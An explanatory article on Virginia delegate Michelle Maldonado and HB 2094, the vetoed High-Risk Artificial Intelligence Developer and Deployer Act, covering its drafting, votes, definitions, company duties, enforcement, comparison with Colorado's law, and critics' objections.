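# Michelle Maldonado and Virginia's vetoed high-risk AI bill, HB 2094

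## Michelle Maldonado and how HB 2094 was written and passed

Michelle Lopes Maldonado is a technology lawyer who served as a Democrat in the Virginia House of Delegates, the lower chamber of the state legislature, from January 2022 to May 2026. In 2025 she sponsored HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act. The bill would have required private companies to guard against discrimination when using AI to decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It passed both chambers in February by a few votes. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24.

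In an experiment, researchers at Lehigh University had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, evaluate mortgage applications. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than white applicants with identical financial profiles. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, cited the study in Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* when he warned that such models could perpetuate discrimination. A system can discriminate without being given an applicant's race because zip codes can stand in for race, a point that a policy fellow made to Virginia legislators in 2024 while they were working on Maldonado's earlier bill.

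Maldonado practised technology, corporate and government contracts law at Reed Smith and Dentons and was later senior counsel and a business development director at the internet company AOL, according to ITIF's *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*, her staff biography at the Washington think tank she joined in June 2026. She won her House seat in 2021 after beating the incumbent, Lee Carter, in the Democratic primary. As a delegate, she founded and chaired the legislature's Technology and Innovation Caucus. Virginia DHCD's *Delegate Michelle Maldonado*, a biography from the state housing department, describes the caucus as bipartisan and open to both chambers.

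Two other positions mattered more to HB 2094. Maldonado sat on the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a panel of delegates and senators that studies technology bills between sessions, and on the steering committee of a national group of state lawmakers.

### The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

Maroney started the group, announcing his plans in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. By October 2024 it had over 200 members from more than 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank, convened the meetings, some open to outside experts and others limited to lawmakers and their staff. Maroney chaired the steering committee, which chose the topics. Maldonado sat on the committee with Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas and Democrats from several other states, including Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored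 that state's AI act.

The idea came out of an earlier fight over data privacy, in which technology companies had complained about having to follow a different law in every state. Maroney thought that legislators who talked early could agree on common concepts and definitions and still tailor their own bills. His own AI bill failed in Connecticut in 2024 but, as Pluribus News reported, became the model for the Colorado AI Act, the first broad state law on discrimination by high-risk AI. Members then planned to release draft model bills by January 2025. They added in their open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that no member was endorsing another's draft. In early February 2025, the government relations firm MultiState counted 17 bills of the Colorado and Connecticut type in 10 states (*Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems*, 2025).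 Maldonado had introduced one of them, and Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland senator on the same committee, had introduced another.

The group seems to have carried Colorado's approach from state to state, though more through shared drafts and vocabulary than through any agreed text. Texas suggests that its influence was limited. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee, wrote his AI bill with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, and the Future of Privacy Forum denied any part in it.

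Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, made that denial in a reply to critics published on February 25, 2025. Opponents of state AI laws had attacked the Forum on social media and in an op-ed. Judging by his rebuttals, they accused it of importing European-style regulation, of partisanship, and of using government grants to support the lawmakers' group. Polonetsky answered that over 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector, that the grants paid for other work, and that lawmakers drove the agenda. The Forum nevertheless withdrew from the group the same day, five days after HB 2094 cleared the legislature.

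### HB 747, the first attempt

Maldonado filed her first bill on the subject, HB 747, on January 9, 2024, about four months before Colorado enacted its law. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024) divided duties the same way HB 2094 later would. It required developers, the companies that build a high-risk system, to document it for deployers, the companies that use it on people. It required deployers to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data and risk of discrimination.

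The bill also went well beyond discrimination. It would have required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to assess possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights before offering a system to anyone in Virginia. It did not exempt banks, insurers or health care providers.

The generative AI duties lasted less than a month. On February 5 the House technology committee took up a substitute, which in Virginia replaces a bill's whole text, and the February print of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024) omits those duties. The substitute was harsher in one respect, perhaps by accident. It required deployers to avoid foreseeable discrimination, whereas the January text had required only that they use reasonable care to avoid it.

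The committee carried the bill over to 2025 by voice vote that same day. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *VA HB747*, records the vote but not the reason. The most likely reason is that members wanted time to study the bill, since the technology commission's AI subcommittee spent the summer and fall on HB 747 and four other bills. Maldonado was one of the subcommittee's four members.

The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) describes how the bill changed during the commission's work. On September 3, Gates Palissery, a doctoral candidate on a policy fellowship, compared possible wording for Virginia with measures in Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Adam Ebbin, asked staff to merge HB 747 with Senator Lashrecse Aird's bill on government use of AI, but two weeks later the two sponsors were still presenting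 their bills separately, and the bills were never merged. Several stakeholders objected that a company often cannot tell whether a software package contains AI, and that keeping an inventory of all its software would be a burden.

In October Maldonado set out what she meant to add:

- a clearer duty of care for developers
- a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume a company had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise
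- a chance to fix a violation before facing penalties
- external audits

On December 3 the subcommittee unanimously approved the bill and the full commission endorsed it, but both did so only "in concept" because Maldonado was still revising the text in response to comments. The endorsement is therefore fairly weak evidence of support for the version she filed five weeks later.

### Three versions of HB 2094

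Maldonado filed HB 2094 on January 7, 2025. It kept the developer and deployer duties, enforcement by the attorney general alone, and HB 747's penalties of up to $1,000 for a violation and $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one. Much of the rest was new. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), in its January 7 print, gives people a right to reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to appeal it. Companies may get 45 days to cure a violation, and banks, insurers and some health care uses get exemptions. The bill also replaced HB 747's "controlling factor", the degree of AI influence that brings a system under the law, with Colorado's term "substantial factor", but defined it more narrowly than Colorado had. The narrow definition was in the bill as filed, so it was not a concession to opponents during the session.

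This first version covered integrators, who build someone else's AI into their own software, and distributors, who would have had to pull a system from the market if they had reason to think it broke the law. It applied to the "cost or terms" of a loan or an insurance policy as well as to refusals. Banks were exempt only if their regulators already imposed rules at least as strict, including regular audits for discrimination.

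The House technology committee's substitute, the January 27 print of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), removed distributors from the bill and exempted telehealth. It also deleted "cost or terms", so the bill no longer protected people who were charged more because of an algorithm but not refused. To be exempt, a bank now needed only a regulator that had published some guidance on high-risk AI, however mild.

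Other changes in the same print were tougher on business. Developers were now subject to the duty of care that Maldonado had promised in October. Deployers could claim the presumption of reasonable care only after an outside auditor from the attorney general's list had examined the system for bias. Deployers also had to tell people of a decision within three business days and post the results of their latest impact assessment online.

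Little of that second group survived. On February 3, the full House rejected this substitute in favour of one from the Appropriations Committee, then adopted amendments from Maldonado. Integrators were probably removed at this stage, since MultiState describes them as already gone from the House-passed bill. The Senate's General Laws and Technology Committee then proposed its own substitute. The February 12 draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) requires no outside audit or online posting of assessment results, and it replaces the three-day deadline with "without undue delay". A developer's duty of care covers only the "intended and contracted uses" of its product. The bank exemption extends to banks' service providers, and the insurance exemption extends to systems that other firms build for insurers.

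The Senate draft also narrowed the right to an explanation and an appeal. The January versions gave that right to anyone who received an adverse decision from a high-risk system, but the Senate draft limited it to decisions based on personal data beyond what the person had given the company directly. An applicant whom a system rejected solely because of the answers on their own application form would have had no right to an explanation.

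The House accepted the Senate's version, and the enrolled text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), repeats that version's limit on developers' duties word for word. Maldonado told the Senate committee on February 12 that every stakeholder who had approached its members "got something out of this bill", and that each had also failed to get something they wanted into it. Andrews's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* reports that representatives of Verizon and of the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended text at the same meeting.

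### The votes

The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025) gives the vote count at each stage, and *HB 2094* (2025) from Plural, another bill tracker, gives the same counts.

| Date in 2025 | Body | Yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology subcommittee | 6–4 |
| January 27 | House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee | 12–10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12–10 |
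| February 4 | House of Delegates | 51–47 |
| February 12 | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| February 14 | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee | 9–4 |
| February 19 | Senate | 21–19 |
| February 20 | House, accepting the Senate's version | 52–46 |

Accounts differ on whether HB 2094 was bipartisan. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wrote in *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) that it had passed with "bipartisan support". MultiState attributed its progress to "slim Democratic majorities".

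The vote totals fit MultiState's description much better. Democrats held 51 of the 100 House seats and 21 of the 40 Senate seats that winter, which match the yes votes on February 4 and February 19. The House technology committee voted 12–10, and it had twelve Democrats and ten Republicans, according to the membership list in BillTrack50's *Virginia House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee*. The totals don't show how each member voted, so any of these counts could include Republican yes votes offset by Democratic no votes. But the final House vote had 52 yes votes, one more than the number of Democrats, so at least one Republican must have voted for the Senate's version. "Bipartisan" is defensible on that narrow basis, but nothing in the floor totals points to much Republican support. Without that support, the bill had no prospect of getting the two-thirds vote needed to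 override a veto.

### Her other technology bills

Maldonado also worked on synthetic media, which are images, audio and video made or altered with AI, called deepfakes when they imitate real people. In 2024 she carried HB 697, on their use in fraud and defamation, and pressed for a single legal definition that other AI bills could share. The technology commission also endorsed HB 697 in concept. In 2025 she was one of the sponsors of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025), on high-risk AI in government agencies, which HB 2094 did not cover.

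Youngkin signed Maldonado's HB 2124, the Synthetic Digital Content Act, on March 24, 2025, the same day he vetoed HB 2094. HB 2124 extended Virginia's law on defamation, slander and libel to synthetic content and made it a misdemeanor to use such content to commit fraud. The person depicted could sue. The bill also required the attorney general to convene a work group on how well existing law was being enforced. The Transparency Coalition reported that the signing made HB 2124 law, but it gave no effective date and did not make clear whether the legislature first had to re-enact the new offense and the right to sue in a second vote in 2026.

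## What HB 2094 covered and what it required of companies

HB 2094 would have applied from July 1, 2026 to companies whose AI systems made important decisions about Virginians with little or no human input. How little is the hardest question in the text, and one example shows why. A company that rents apartments buys a tenant-screening score from a software vendor. The vendor's model computes the score from the applicant's form, credit history and eviction records. In the bill's terms the vendor is the developer and the landlord is the deployer. The landlord might use the score in three ways:

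- **Case A:** software rejects every applicant below a cutoff automatically.
- **Case B:** a manager reads each file, including the score, and decides.
- **Case C:** software lists the applicants to reject, and a manager approves the list unread.

### The definitions

The harm at issue is algorithmic discrimination, meaning the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavouring people because of a protected trait. The enrolled text from the Virginia General Assembly lists thirteen traits, including race, sex, age, disability and limited English, and adds any other class that state or federal law protects. Because the treatment or impact must be "unlawful", the bill created no new kind of discrimination. The landlord's score would have to produce a disparity that some other law, such as fair housing law, already forbade, whether or not the landlord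 intended it.

The bill covered only systems based on machine learning, meaning statistical models built from data. It would have applied to a tenant score from a model trained on past tenants' payment records, but not to one from a points formula the landlord wrote by hand. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the Virginia and Colorado definitions would both cover decades-old software. That warning applies better to Colorado, whose act covers any "machine-based" system that infers outputs from inputs.

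A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets or is refused any of nine things:

1. parole, probation, a pardon or other release from incarceration or court supervision
2. education
3. access to employment
4. a financial or lending service
5. access to health care
6. housing
7. insurance
8. marital status
9. a legal service

Refusing to rent to someone plainly counts. Demanding a larger deposit because of a low score probably does not.

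Three further definitions determine whether the landlord's system is high-risk. A high-risk system is one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. A substantial factor is an AI output that can alter the outcome and is the principal basis for the decision. Principal basis means using a high-risk system's output to make a decision without "(i) human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention or ..." by a person.

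Read literally, the definitions are circular because the last refers back to the first. A system is high-risk only if someone uses the output of a high-risk system in a certain way. A court would probably ignore the word "high-risk" in the last definition. The Senate committee's draft introduced another drafting error. The January versions required a factor that "is" the principal basis, but the February 12 draft and the enrolled text require one that "uses" the principal basis, which makes little sense. A second sentence in the definition mostly fixes this by including any AI recommendation "used as the principal basis" for a decision.

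### What "or" means in case C

The bill covers case A, where no human takes part. It does not cover case B, because a person reviews each file and thinks about it, even if the score strongly influences the manager. In case C, the manager approves the list, but nobody gives any applicant meaningful consideration. The bill applies to case C if the absence of either human involvement or meaningful consideration is enough, but not if both must be absent, because the manager's approval counts as involvement.

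Ordinary English favours the landlord, because a hiker "without food or water" has neither. The numbering points the other way, since (i) and (ii) look like alternatives. The question isn't settled by the argument, which lawyers often make, that every phrase in a statute must have some effect. Anyone who considers a decision meaningfully is also involved in it, so item (ii) adds nothing if both must be absent, and item (i) adds nothing if either absence is enough.

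The bill's final section directs courts to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly. A court could decide that a definition is neither a protection nor an exemption, but covering case C still seems the better reading. Otherwise a company could avoid every duty in the bill by having someone click "approve". Lawyers had not settled on an interpretation. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, a law firm's client alert, describes covered systems as operating "without meaningful human oversight" in one place and "without human oversight" in another. EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a letter from consumer advocates to state senators, calls the definition a loophole.

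Case C has two other weak points. One is the phrase "specifically intended". The law firm Alston & Bird read it as meaning the developer's intention, so a system might not be high-risk if a deployer used it in a way the developer didn't intend. A vendor that markets its score as an aid to human judgment could then say it never intended managers to approve lists without reading them. On that reading, even case A is in doubt if the vendor's materials tell landlords not to automate rejections.

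The other is a list of four tasks that take a system out of the high-risk category:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of finished human work
- detecting patterns in past decisions
- performing "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision"

A vendor could call almost any score preparatory. CSIS points out that the EU's AI Act contains the same four exceptions. Colorado's act has only two of them and leaves out the one for preparatory tasks.

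The bill also excludes nineteen named technologies, including spreadsheets, databases, self-driving vehicle technology and anti-fraud tools that don't use facial recognition. Colorado excludes nearly the same list, but only when the technology does not make, or act as a substantial factor in, a consequential decision. Virginia's bill omits that condition, so a chatbot that answers renters' questions and makes recommendations would be exempt, however much it influenced a decision, if it operated under a policy prohibiting discriminatory or unlawful content.

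### Job applicants and parole

The bill protects "consumers", defined as Virginia residents acting only in an individual or household context. The definition excludes anyone acting in a "commercial or employment context", yet the bill lists access to employment among its consequential decisions. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) describes the exclusion as a carve-out for employers using AI, but Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, thought that applicants remain consumers because they seek work for personal reasons and don't yet act for the business. Employees scored on their productivity by an AI system would fall outside the definition.

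Ogletree Deakins has the stronger case. If applicants were not consumers, the employment item would protect nobody. The drafting history also fits this reading, since the Virginia General Assembly's January 7 print listed "employment" and the January 27 substitute changed it to "access to employment". Under this reading, the bill covers hiring but not pay, promotion or discipline. EPIC wanted the exclusion removed so that the bill would protect workers too.

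The parole item is harder to apply. A parole board can't be a deployer, because deployers must be "persons" and the bill's definition of a person excludes "any government or political subdivision". A vendor that sells risk scores only to parole boards isn't a developer either, because a developer is someone who supplies deployers or consumers. Greenberg Traurig found it unclear which private decisions the parole and marital-status items could cover. A private contractor that supervises people on probation might qualify, but only if the contractor itself made the decision.

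The item may be left over from a list meant for both sectors. Law360's *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model* describes HB 2094 as one of two companion bills, with SB 1214 covering public bodies. Because HB 2094 excluded government, a public school would almost certainly have had no duties under it, which addresses one of CSIS's worries, that such a school would struggle to implement a fifty-page technical standard.

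### The developer's duties

The screening vendor would have to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Senate's rewrite limited this duty to the product's intended and contracted uses. If the contract required a manager to review every file but the landlord automated the rejections, the vendor could argue that its duty did not cover them.

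Before supplying the system, the vendor would also have to give the landlord documentation of:

- its purpose, intended uses and expected benefits
- its known limitations, including risks of discrimination
- how the vendor tested its performance and what it did to reduce those risks
- what outputs it produces, and how people should use and monitor it

The documentation must be good enough for the landlord to complete an impact assessment. The vendor has 90 days to update the documentation after a deliberate change that creates a new material risk of discrimination. The vendor does not have to disclose trade secrets.

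The enrolled bill did not require developers to describe their training data. The January 7 print had required them to explain how they governed that data and checked its sources for bias. The January 27 substitute reduced this to a high-level summary, which the enrolled bill dropped. Alston & Bird's comparison of Virginia and Colorado wrongly lists the duty in both states. Colorado did require developers to describe their data governance, and also to summarize the types of data used in training. Without such a requirement, a Virginia landlord might never have learned from the vendor that a model was trained mostly on tenants in another state.

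HB 2094 also required developers of high-risk generative AI to make synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as synthetic when the system produced them. Consumers had to be able to detect the marking with industry-standard tools or tools from the developer. Ogletree Deakins thought this provision was aimed at deepfakes. The enrolled bill would have covered few of them, because the duty applied only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary image generator isn't intended to decide who gets a home or a loan. The duty also exempted text-only content, such as summaries of applicants written by a screening system.

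### The deployer's duties

The landlord would owe the same reasonable care, but its duty would not be limited to intended and contracted uses. Neither company would violate the bill just because discrimination occurred. A violation would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care and met its specific duties.

Before using the score, the landlord needs a risk management program that sets out the principles, processes and staff for finding and reducing discrimination. It also needs an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, performance and reliability, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and plans for monitoring the system after launch. The landlord must keep its records, including the raw data used for evaluation, for at least three years after it stops using the system.

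A company must repeat the assessment before relying on a "significant update". Alston & Bird noted that the bill does not define that term. Both January versions had defined it as a release that significantly changed a system's use or key functions and created a risk of discrimination. With the definition deleted, a company has to guess which of its vendor's software updates require a new assessment.

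A deployer that uses a system "to interact with a consumer" must give notice describing the system in plain language, including which personal characteristics it measures, how it measures them, and why they are relevant to the decision. This duty may not cover tenant screening, because a computer that calculates a score in the background doesn't clearly interact with the applicant. Colorado avoided this gap by requiring notice whenever a system would make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one.

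If the landlord rejects an applicant because of personal data that the applicant did not supply directly, such as a credit or eviction record, three more duties follow. The landlord must:

1. give the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from
2. offer a chance to correct inaccurate data
3. offer an appeal, with human review if that is "technically reasonable and practicable"

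The landlord may refuse an appeal that is not in the applicant's best interest, such as when delay would endanger someone's life. This exception would rarely apply to renting an apartment.

A general exemption might have given the landlord a broader defense. The bill does not restrict a company's ability to "take steps at the request of a consumer prior to entering into a contract", which could cover screening someone who has applied for a lease. The landlord would have to prove that the exemption applied, and a court that followed the instruction to read exemptions narrowly would probably reject an argument that removed most housing decisions from the bill's coverage.

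### The link to Virginia's privacy law

The chance to correct data must follow the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act, the state's general privacy law, which covers far fewer companies than HB 2094. The Code of Virginia's *Scope; exemptions* limits the act to businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers in a year, or of at least 25,000 if more than half their revenue comes from selling such data. Most landlords are too small to meet either threshold.

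Tenant screening raises a second difficulty because the same section, as published by FindLaw, exempts the use of consumer reports to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates it, and that act often covers reports on prospective tenants. Colleges raise a similar problem. Education is on HB 2094's list, but the *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act Summary* from the Virginia Attorney General's Office says consumers cannot make requests under the privacy law to nonprofits or institutions of higher education.

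Whether a deployer would have to let people correct their data depends on how much of the privacy law HB 2094 incorporates. If it incorporates only the correction procedure, every deployer would have to offer correction. If it also incorporates the limits on who is covered, many rejected tenants would get reasons and an appeal but no right to have the underlying record corrected. The first reading fits the bill's purpose better, though the text doesn't rule out the second.

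### Presumptions for following a standard

HB 2094 would have created two legal presumptions. A company that complied with its specific duties under the bill would have received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. A system that conformed to a recognized risk framework would have been presumed to meet the "related requirements" for developers or deployers. The bill names two frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization.

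If the landlord's risk program followed the NIST framework, the landlord could claim that the program met the bill's requirements and that this showed reasonable care. The framework would help less if a tenant was never given a letter of reasons, because following a general risk framework doesn't show that a particular tenant received one.

CSIS observes that Virginia's presumption goes further than Colorado's law, which used the frameworks to judge risk programs and as a condition for a defense in court. The presumption is also loosely worded, covering any other nationally or internationally recognized framework, "or parts thereof", without requiring that the framework be as strict as the bill. The bill's list of frameworks for designing a risk program does include that requirement.

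### Enforcement and a worked penalty

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. If the office had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, it could demand documents from a company, which could withhold trade secrets if it said it was doing so. The office could also ask a court to order the company to stop the conduct and pay civil penalties and legal costs. A rejected rental applicant could not sue under the bill but could still sue under existing law, for example for housing discrimination.

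A company had two ways to cure a violation. If it found the problem itself, through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or any other method, it had a defense in court if it fixed the problem within 45 days, sent the attorney general evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the bill. If the attorney general found the problem, the office had to consult the company about whether a cure was possible. It could then decide whether to allow 45 days for one, weighing factors that included the number of violations and the company's size.

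Suppose the landlord in case A automatically rejects 200 applicants because of their credit records and offers none of them reasons, correction or an appeal. The bill makes each violation separate but doesn't explain what counts as one violation. The possible totals, before legal costs, differ enormously:

| Way of counting | Violations | If not willful | If willful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty practice | 1 | up to $1,000 | $1,000–$10,000 |
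| One per tenant | 200 | up to $200,000 | $200,000–$2 million |
| One per tenant for each missing item | 600 | up to $600,000 | $600,000–$6 million |

It seems most natural to count violations of these duties per tenant, since the landlord owes the duties to each consumer. Ogletree Deakins likewise warned that penalties could add up quickly when a system affects many people. But the landlord owes only one impact assessment per system, or per group of comparable systems, so failing to complete it might cost $1,000 however many people the system had rejected.

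Curing the violation might also be difficult. The landlord could send 200 letters within 45 days, but the defense also requires evidence that it had mitigated the harm, and by then other tenants might have the apartments.

### Comparison with Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) has the same basic structure as HB 2094. Both bills require developers and deployers to use reasonable care, and both let only the attorney general enforce them. The table compares HB 2094 with the Colorado act as first passed, before the General Assembly rewrote it in *Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*.

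| | Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| AI influence test | Output is the "principal basis" for the decision | Output "assists in making" the decision and could alter it |
| Reports to the attorney general | No routine reports | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination; developers must also report likely discrimination |
| Public statements | Deployers summarize how they manage risk | Developers and deployers also list their types of high-risk systems; deployers post theirs online |
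| Small-business exemption | None | Partial, for deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees |
| Cure | 45 days, by self-discovery or at the attorney general's discretion | Defense for problems a company finds and fixes while following a recognized framework; no fixed deadline |

HB 2094 differs most from Colorado's act in its influence test. Colorado's act would cover the landlord in all three cases, including case B, because a score that a manager reads and weighs assists in the decision. Colorado's penalties were also higher, at up to $20,000 per violation according to Alston & Bird, or up to $4 million for 200 violations.

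However, HB 2094 was stricter on small businesses than Colorado's law. Colorado excused small deployers from the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on the developer's assessment. HB 2094 would have required all three, even from a landlord with ten employees. The January 7 version allowed a risk program to reflect a company's size and the cost of compliance, but the January 27 substitute removed that allowance.

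Section 59.1-609(E) of HB 2094 required each deployer to make available, in a "clear and readily available" manner, a statement summarizing how it managed foreseeable risks of discrimination. The law firm Davis Polk was therefore right about deployers when it said that the bill required some public disclosures about risk mitigation. Several commentators, including Greenberg Traurig and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, in an analysis excerpted in *Victory in Virginia*, said that the bill required no public disclosure.

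The section doesn't say who should receive the statement, and a company might have argued that it only had to give it to applicants who asked. But elsewhere the bill names specific recipients, as with reasons "to the consumer" or documentation "to the deployer", so a general duty to publish is the more natural reading. The common claim is correct for developers, since the bill required them to inform only their customers and other developers. The landlord would have had to publish a summary of its safeguards, but the vendor that built the score would not have had to tell the public anything.

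## The objections to HB 2094 and Governor Youngkin's veto

Consumer advocates and business groups both wanted HB 2094 stopped, but for opposite reasons. The advocates thought it let so many companies avoid its requirements that it would protect hardly anyone. Business groups and free-market think tanks thought it would cost companies so much that some would leave the state. These objections are hard to reconcile, since a law that most companies can avoid shouldn't cost most of them much.

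### The advocates' case

Consumer Reports (2025), a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, told the Senate technology committee in a February 11 letter that it opposed the bill unless the Senate amended it. Its policy analyst, Grace Gedye, agreed that companies needed rules. She cited a résumé-screening program whose two best predictors of job performance were having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared. The privacy group EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America also opposed the bill unless it was amended, in a joint letter five days later.

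Gedye objected mainly to the principal-basis test, which limited the bill to AI that makes decisions with little or no human thought. She argued that a vendor could avoid the bill by marketing its product as "assisting" decisions. A company using the product would then judge for itself whether the output was the principal basis for its decisions. If it concluded that the output wasn't, it would make none of the bill's disclosures, and the attorney general would be unlikely to discover that the company was wrong.

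New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, uses a similar definition. Gedye cited researchers at Cornell University who found extremely low compliance with that law and partly blamed the definition. Virginia's attorney general could have demanded documents from a company only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and an applicant who never learns that software rejected her has nothing to report. This is the best-supported objection from either side because it rests on how companies behaved under a comparable law.

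The advocates also wanted an outright ban on discriminatory AI. HB 2094 instead required reasonable care, and a company would be presumed to have met that standard mostly by completing paperwork. Consumer Reports worried that a company might comply with HB 2094 while violating employment law, which would confuse juries, and that courts might apply the weaker standard to older civil rights statutes.

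The last clause of the enrolled text from the Virginia General Assembly largely resolves the first worry. It preserves every legal claim that existed before July 1, 2026, so complying with HB 2094 would not have been a defense to an ordinary discrimination suit. The second worry is harder to dismiss, because no clause can stop judges from reasoning by analogy. EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) overstates the bill's effect in claiming that it "restricts individuals' rights to sue", since the bill left existing rights unchanged.

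### The exemptions

The advocates objected almost as strongly to the bill's exemptions. These are the main ones in the enrolled text:

| Who or what is exempt | Condition |
|---|---|
| Insurers | A state or federal insurance regulator can examine them under existing rules on unfair discrimination, or under AI guidance that helps prevent it |
| Banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders, and their affiliates and service providers | A regulator oversees them under any published guidance or rules on high-risk AI |
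| Telehealth companies | None |
| Health care organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | The AI makes recommendations that a clinician must act on, or does administrative, security, quality or cost work |
| Federally approved systems | A federal agency approved, certified, cleared or developed the system, or it meets federal standards about as strict as the bill |
| Chatbots that inform, recommend and answer questions | They operate under a policy prohibiting discriminatory or unlawful content |

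Under HB 2094, a bank would have had no further obligations if its regulator had published any guidance on high-risk AI, even guidance that did not mention discrimination. The same was true of mortgage lenders, although the Lehigh University experiment that Maroney cited in support of such laws concerned mortgage applications. The federal exemption was similarly loose. An agency might approve a medical system as safe and effective without checking whether it worked equally well for patients of different races. Approval by a body that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae, would also have been enough.

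Consumer Reports cited a sepsis-prediction algorithm that hospitals bought widely and that independent researchers found only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. HB 2094 would not have covered a hospital's use of it, because a clinician has to act on the warning. EPIC described health care providers as an entirely exempt industry. If only the HIPAA exemption applies, that is an overstatement, because a clinic whose software refused patients on its own might still be covered. But the telehealth exemption applies to any "person" that provides telehealth. Read literally, it would exempt a hospital that offers video appointments from the whole bill, even when the hospital used AI to screen job applicants.

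Two clauses restrict the bill's exemptions. One requires a company claiming an exemption to prove that it qualifies, and the other requires courts to read exemptions narrowly. A judge applying the second would probably limit the telehealth exemption to telehealth. The clauses would also help limit the vaguest exemptions, such as the one for internal operations "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer", which CSIS singled out.

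Narrow reading and the burden of proof would have done much less to limit the exemptions for whole industries. An insurer could easily prove that the state regulates it, and even a narrow reading of "insurer" would include it. The burden of proof also applied only to exemptions in the bill's exemptions section. The chatbot exclusion was in the definitions, so the state would probably have had to prove that a chatbot was covered. On balance, the advocates were right about insurers, banks and chatbots, and partly right about health care.

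Some free-market critics disliked the exemptions too. The Pelican Institute's *State Legislation on AI* quotes the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the think tank Maldonado later joined. The Center objected that an insurer using AI to decide on home loans would probably be exempt while a housing association using AI to screen tenants would not, though both decisions affect who gets a home.

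Some defenders of the bill accepted its narrowness. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition testified for it. *Victory in Virginia* reports that he praised a clause letting companies reuse assessments prepared for similar laws elsewhere. His colleague Adam Cappio told Andrews that the bill might shift too many duties from developers to deployers, but that "no bill is perfect" and the deployers' duties were reasonable in practice. A supporter writing in Cardinal News (2025) called the bill "thoughtful and narrow" and said that industry had contributed thoroughly to the drafting.

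The advocates and these defenders disagreed mainly about whether a weak law is better than none. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) says the group was "pleased to see it vetoed". Virginia's history with privacy law probably helps explain that reaction, since a weak AI law could have spread to other states in the same way. According to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), most of the 19 state privacy laws trace back to an industry-approved framework that Virginia was the first to pass, in 2021, and that consumer advocates considered too friendly to business.

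### The case that the bill went too far

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the most detailed case against the bill. In *Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, presented to a House subcommittee on January 27, Thierer (2025) argued that terms such as "consequential decisions" and "substantial factors" were too vague for entrepreneurs to follow. He said companies would have to wait for officials to interpret them in a "highly politicized permitting process". He had a point about vagueness, since lawyers later disagreed about what "principal basis" meant. But the enrolled bill did not require permits, and it would have let a company launch a system without anyone's approval if the company had done the paperwork.

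Thierer also thought the bill treated innovators as guilty until proven innocent. In court, however, the presumption would have favored any company that had met its duties. His complaint applies better to the duties themselves, because a company that skipped its impact assessment could have faced a penalty even if its system had never discriminated against anyone.

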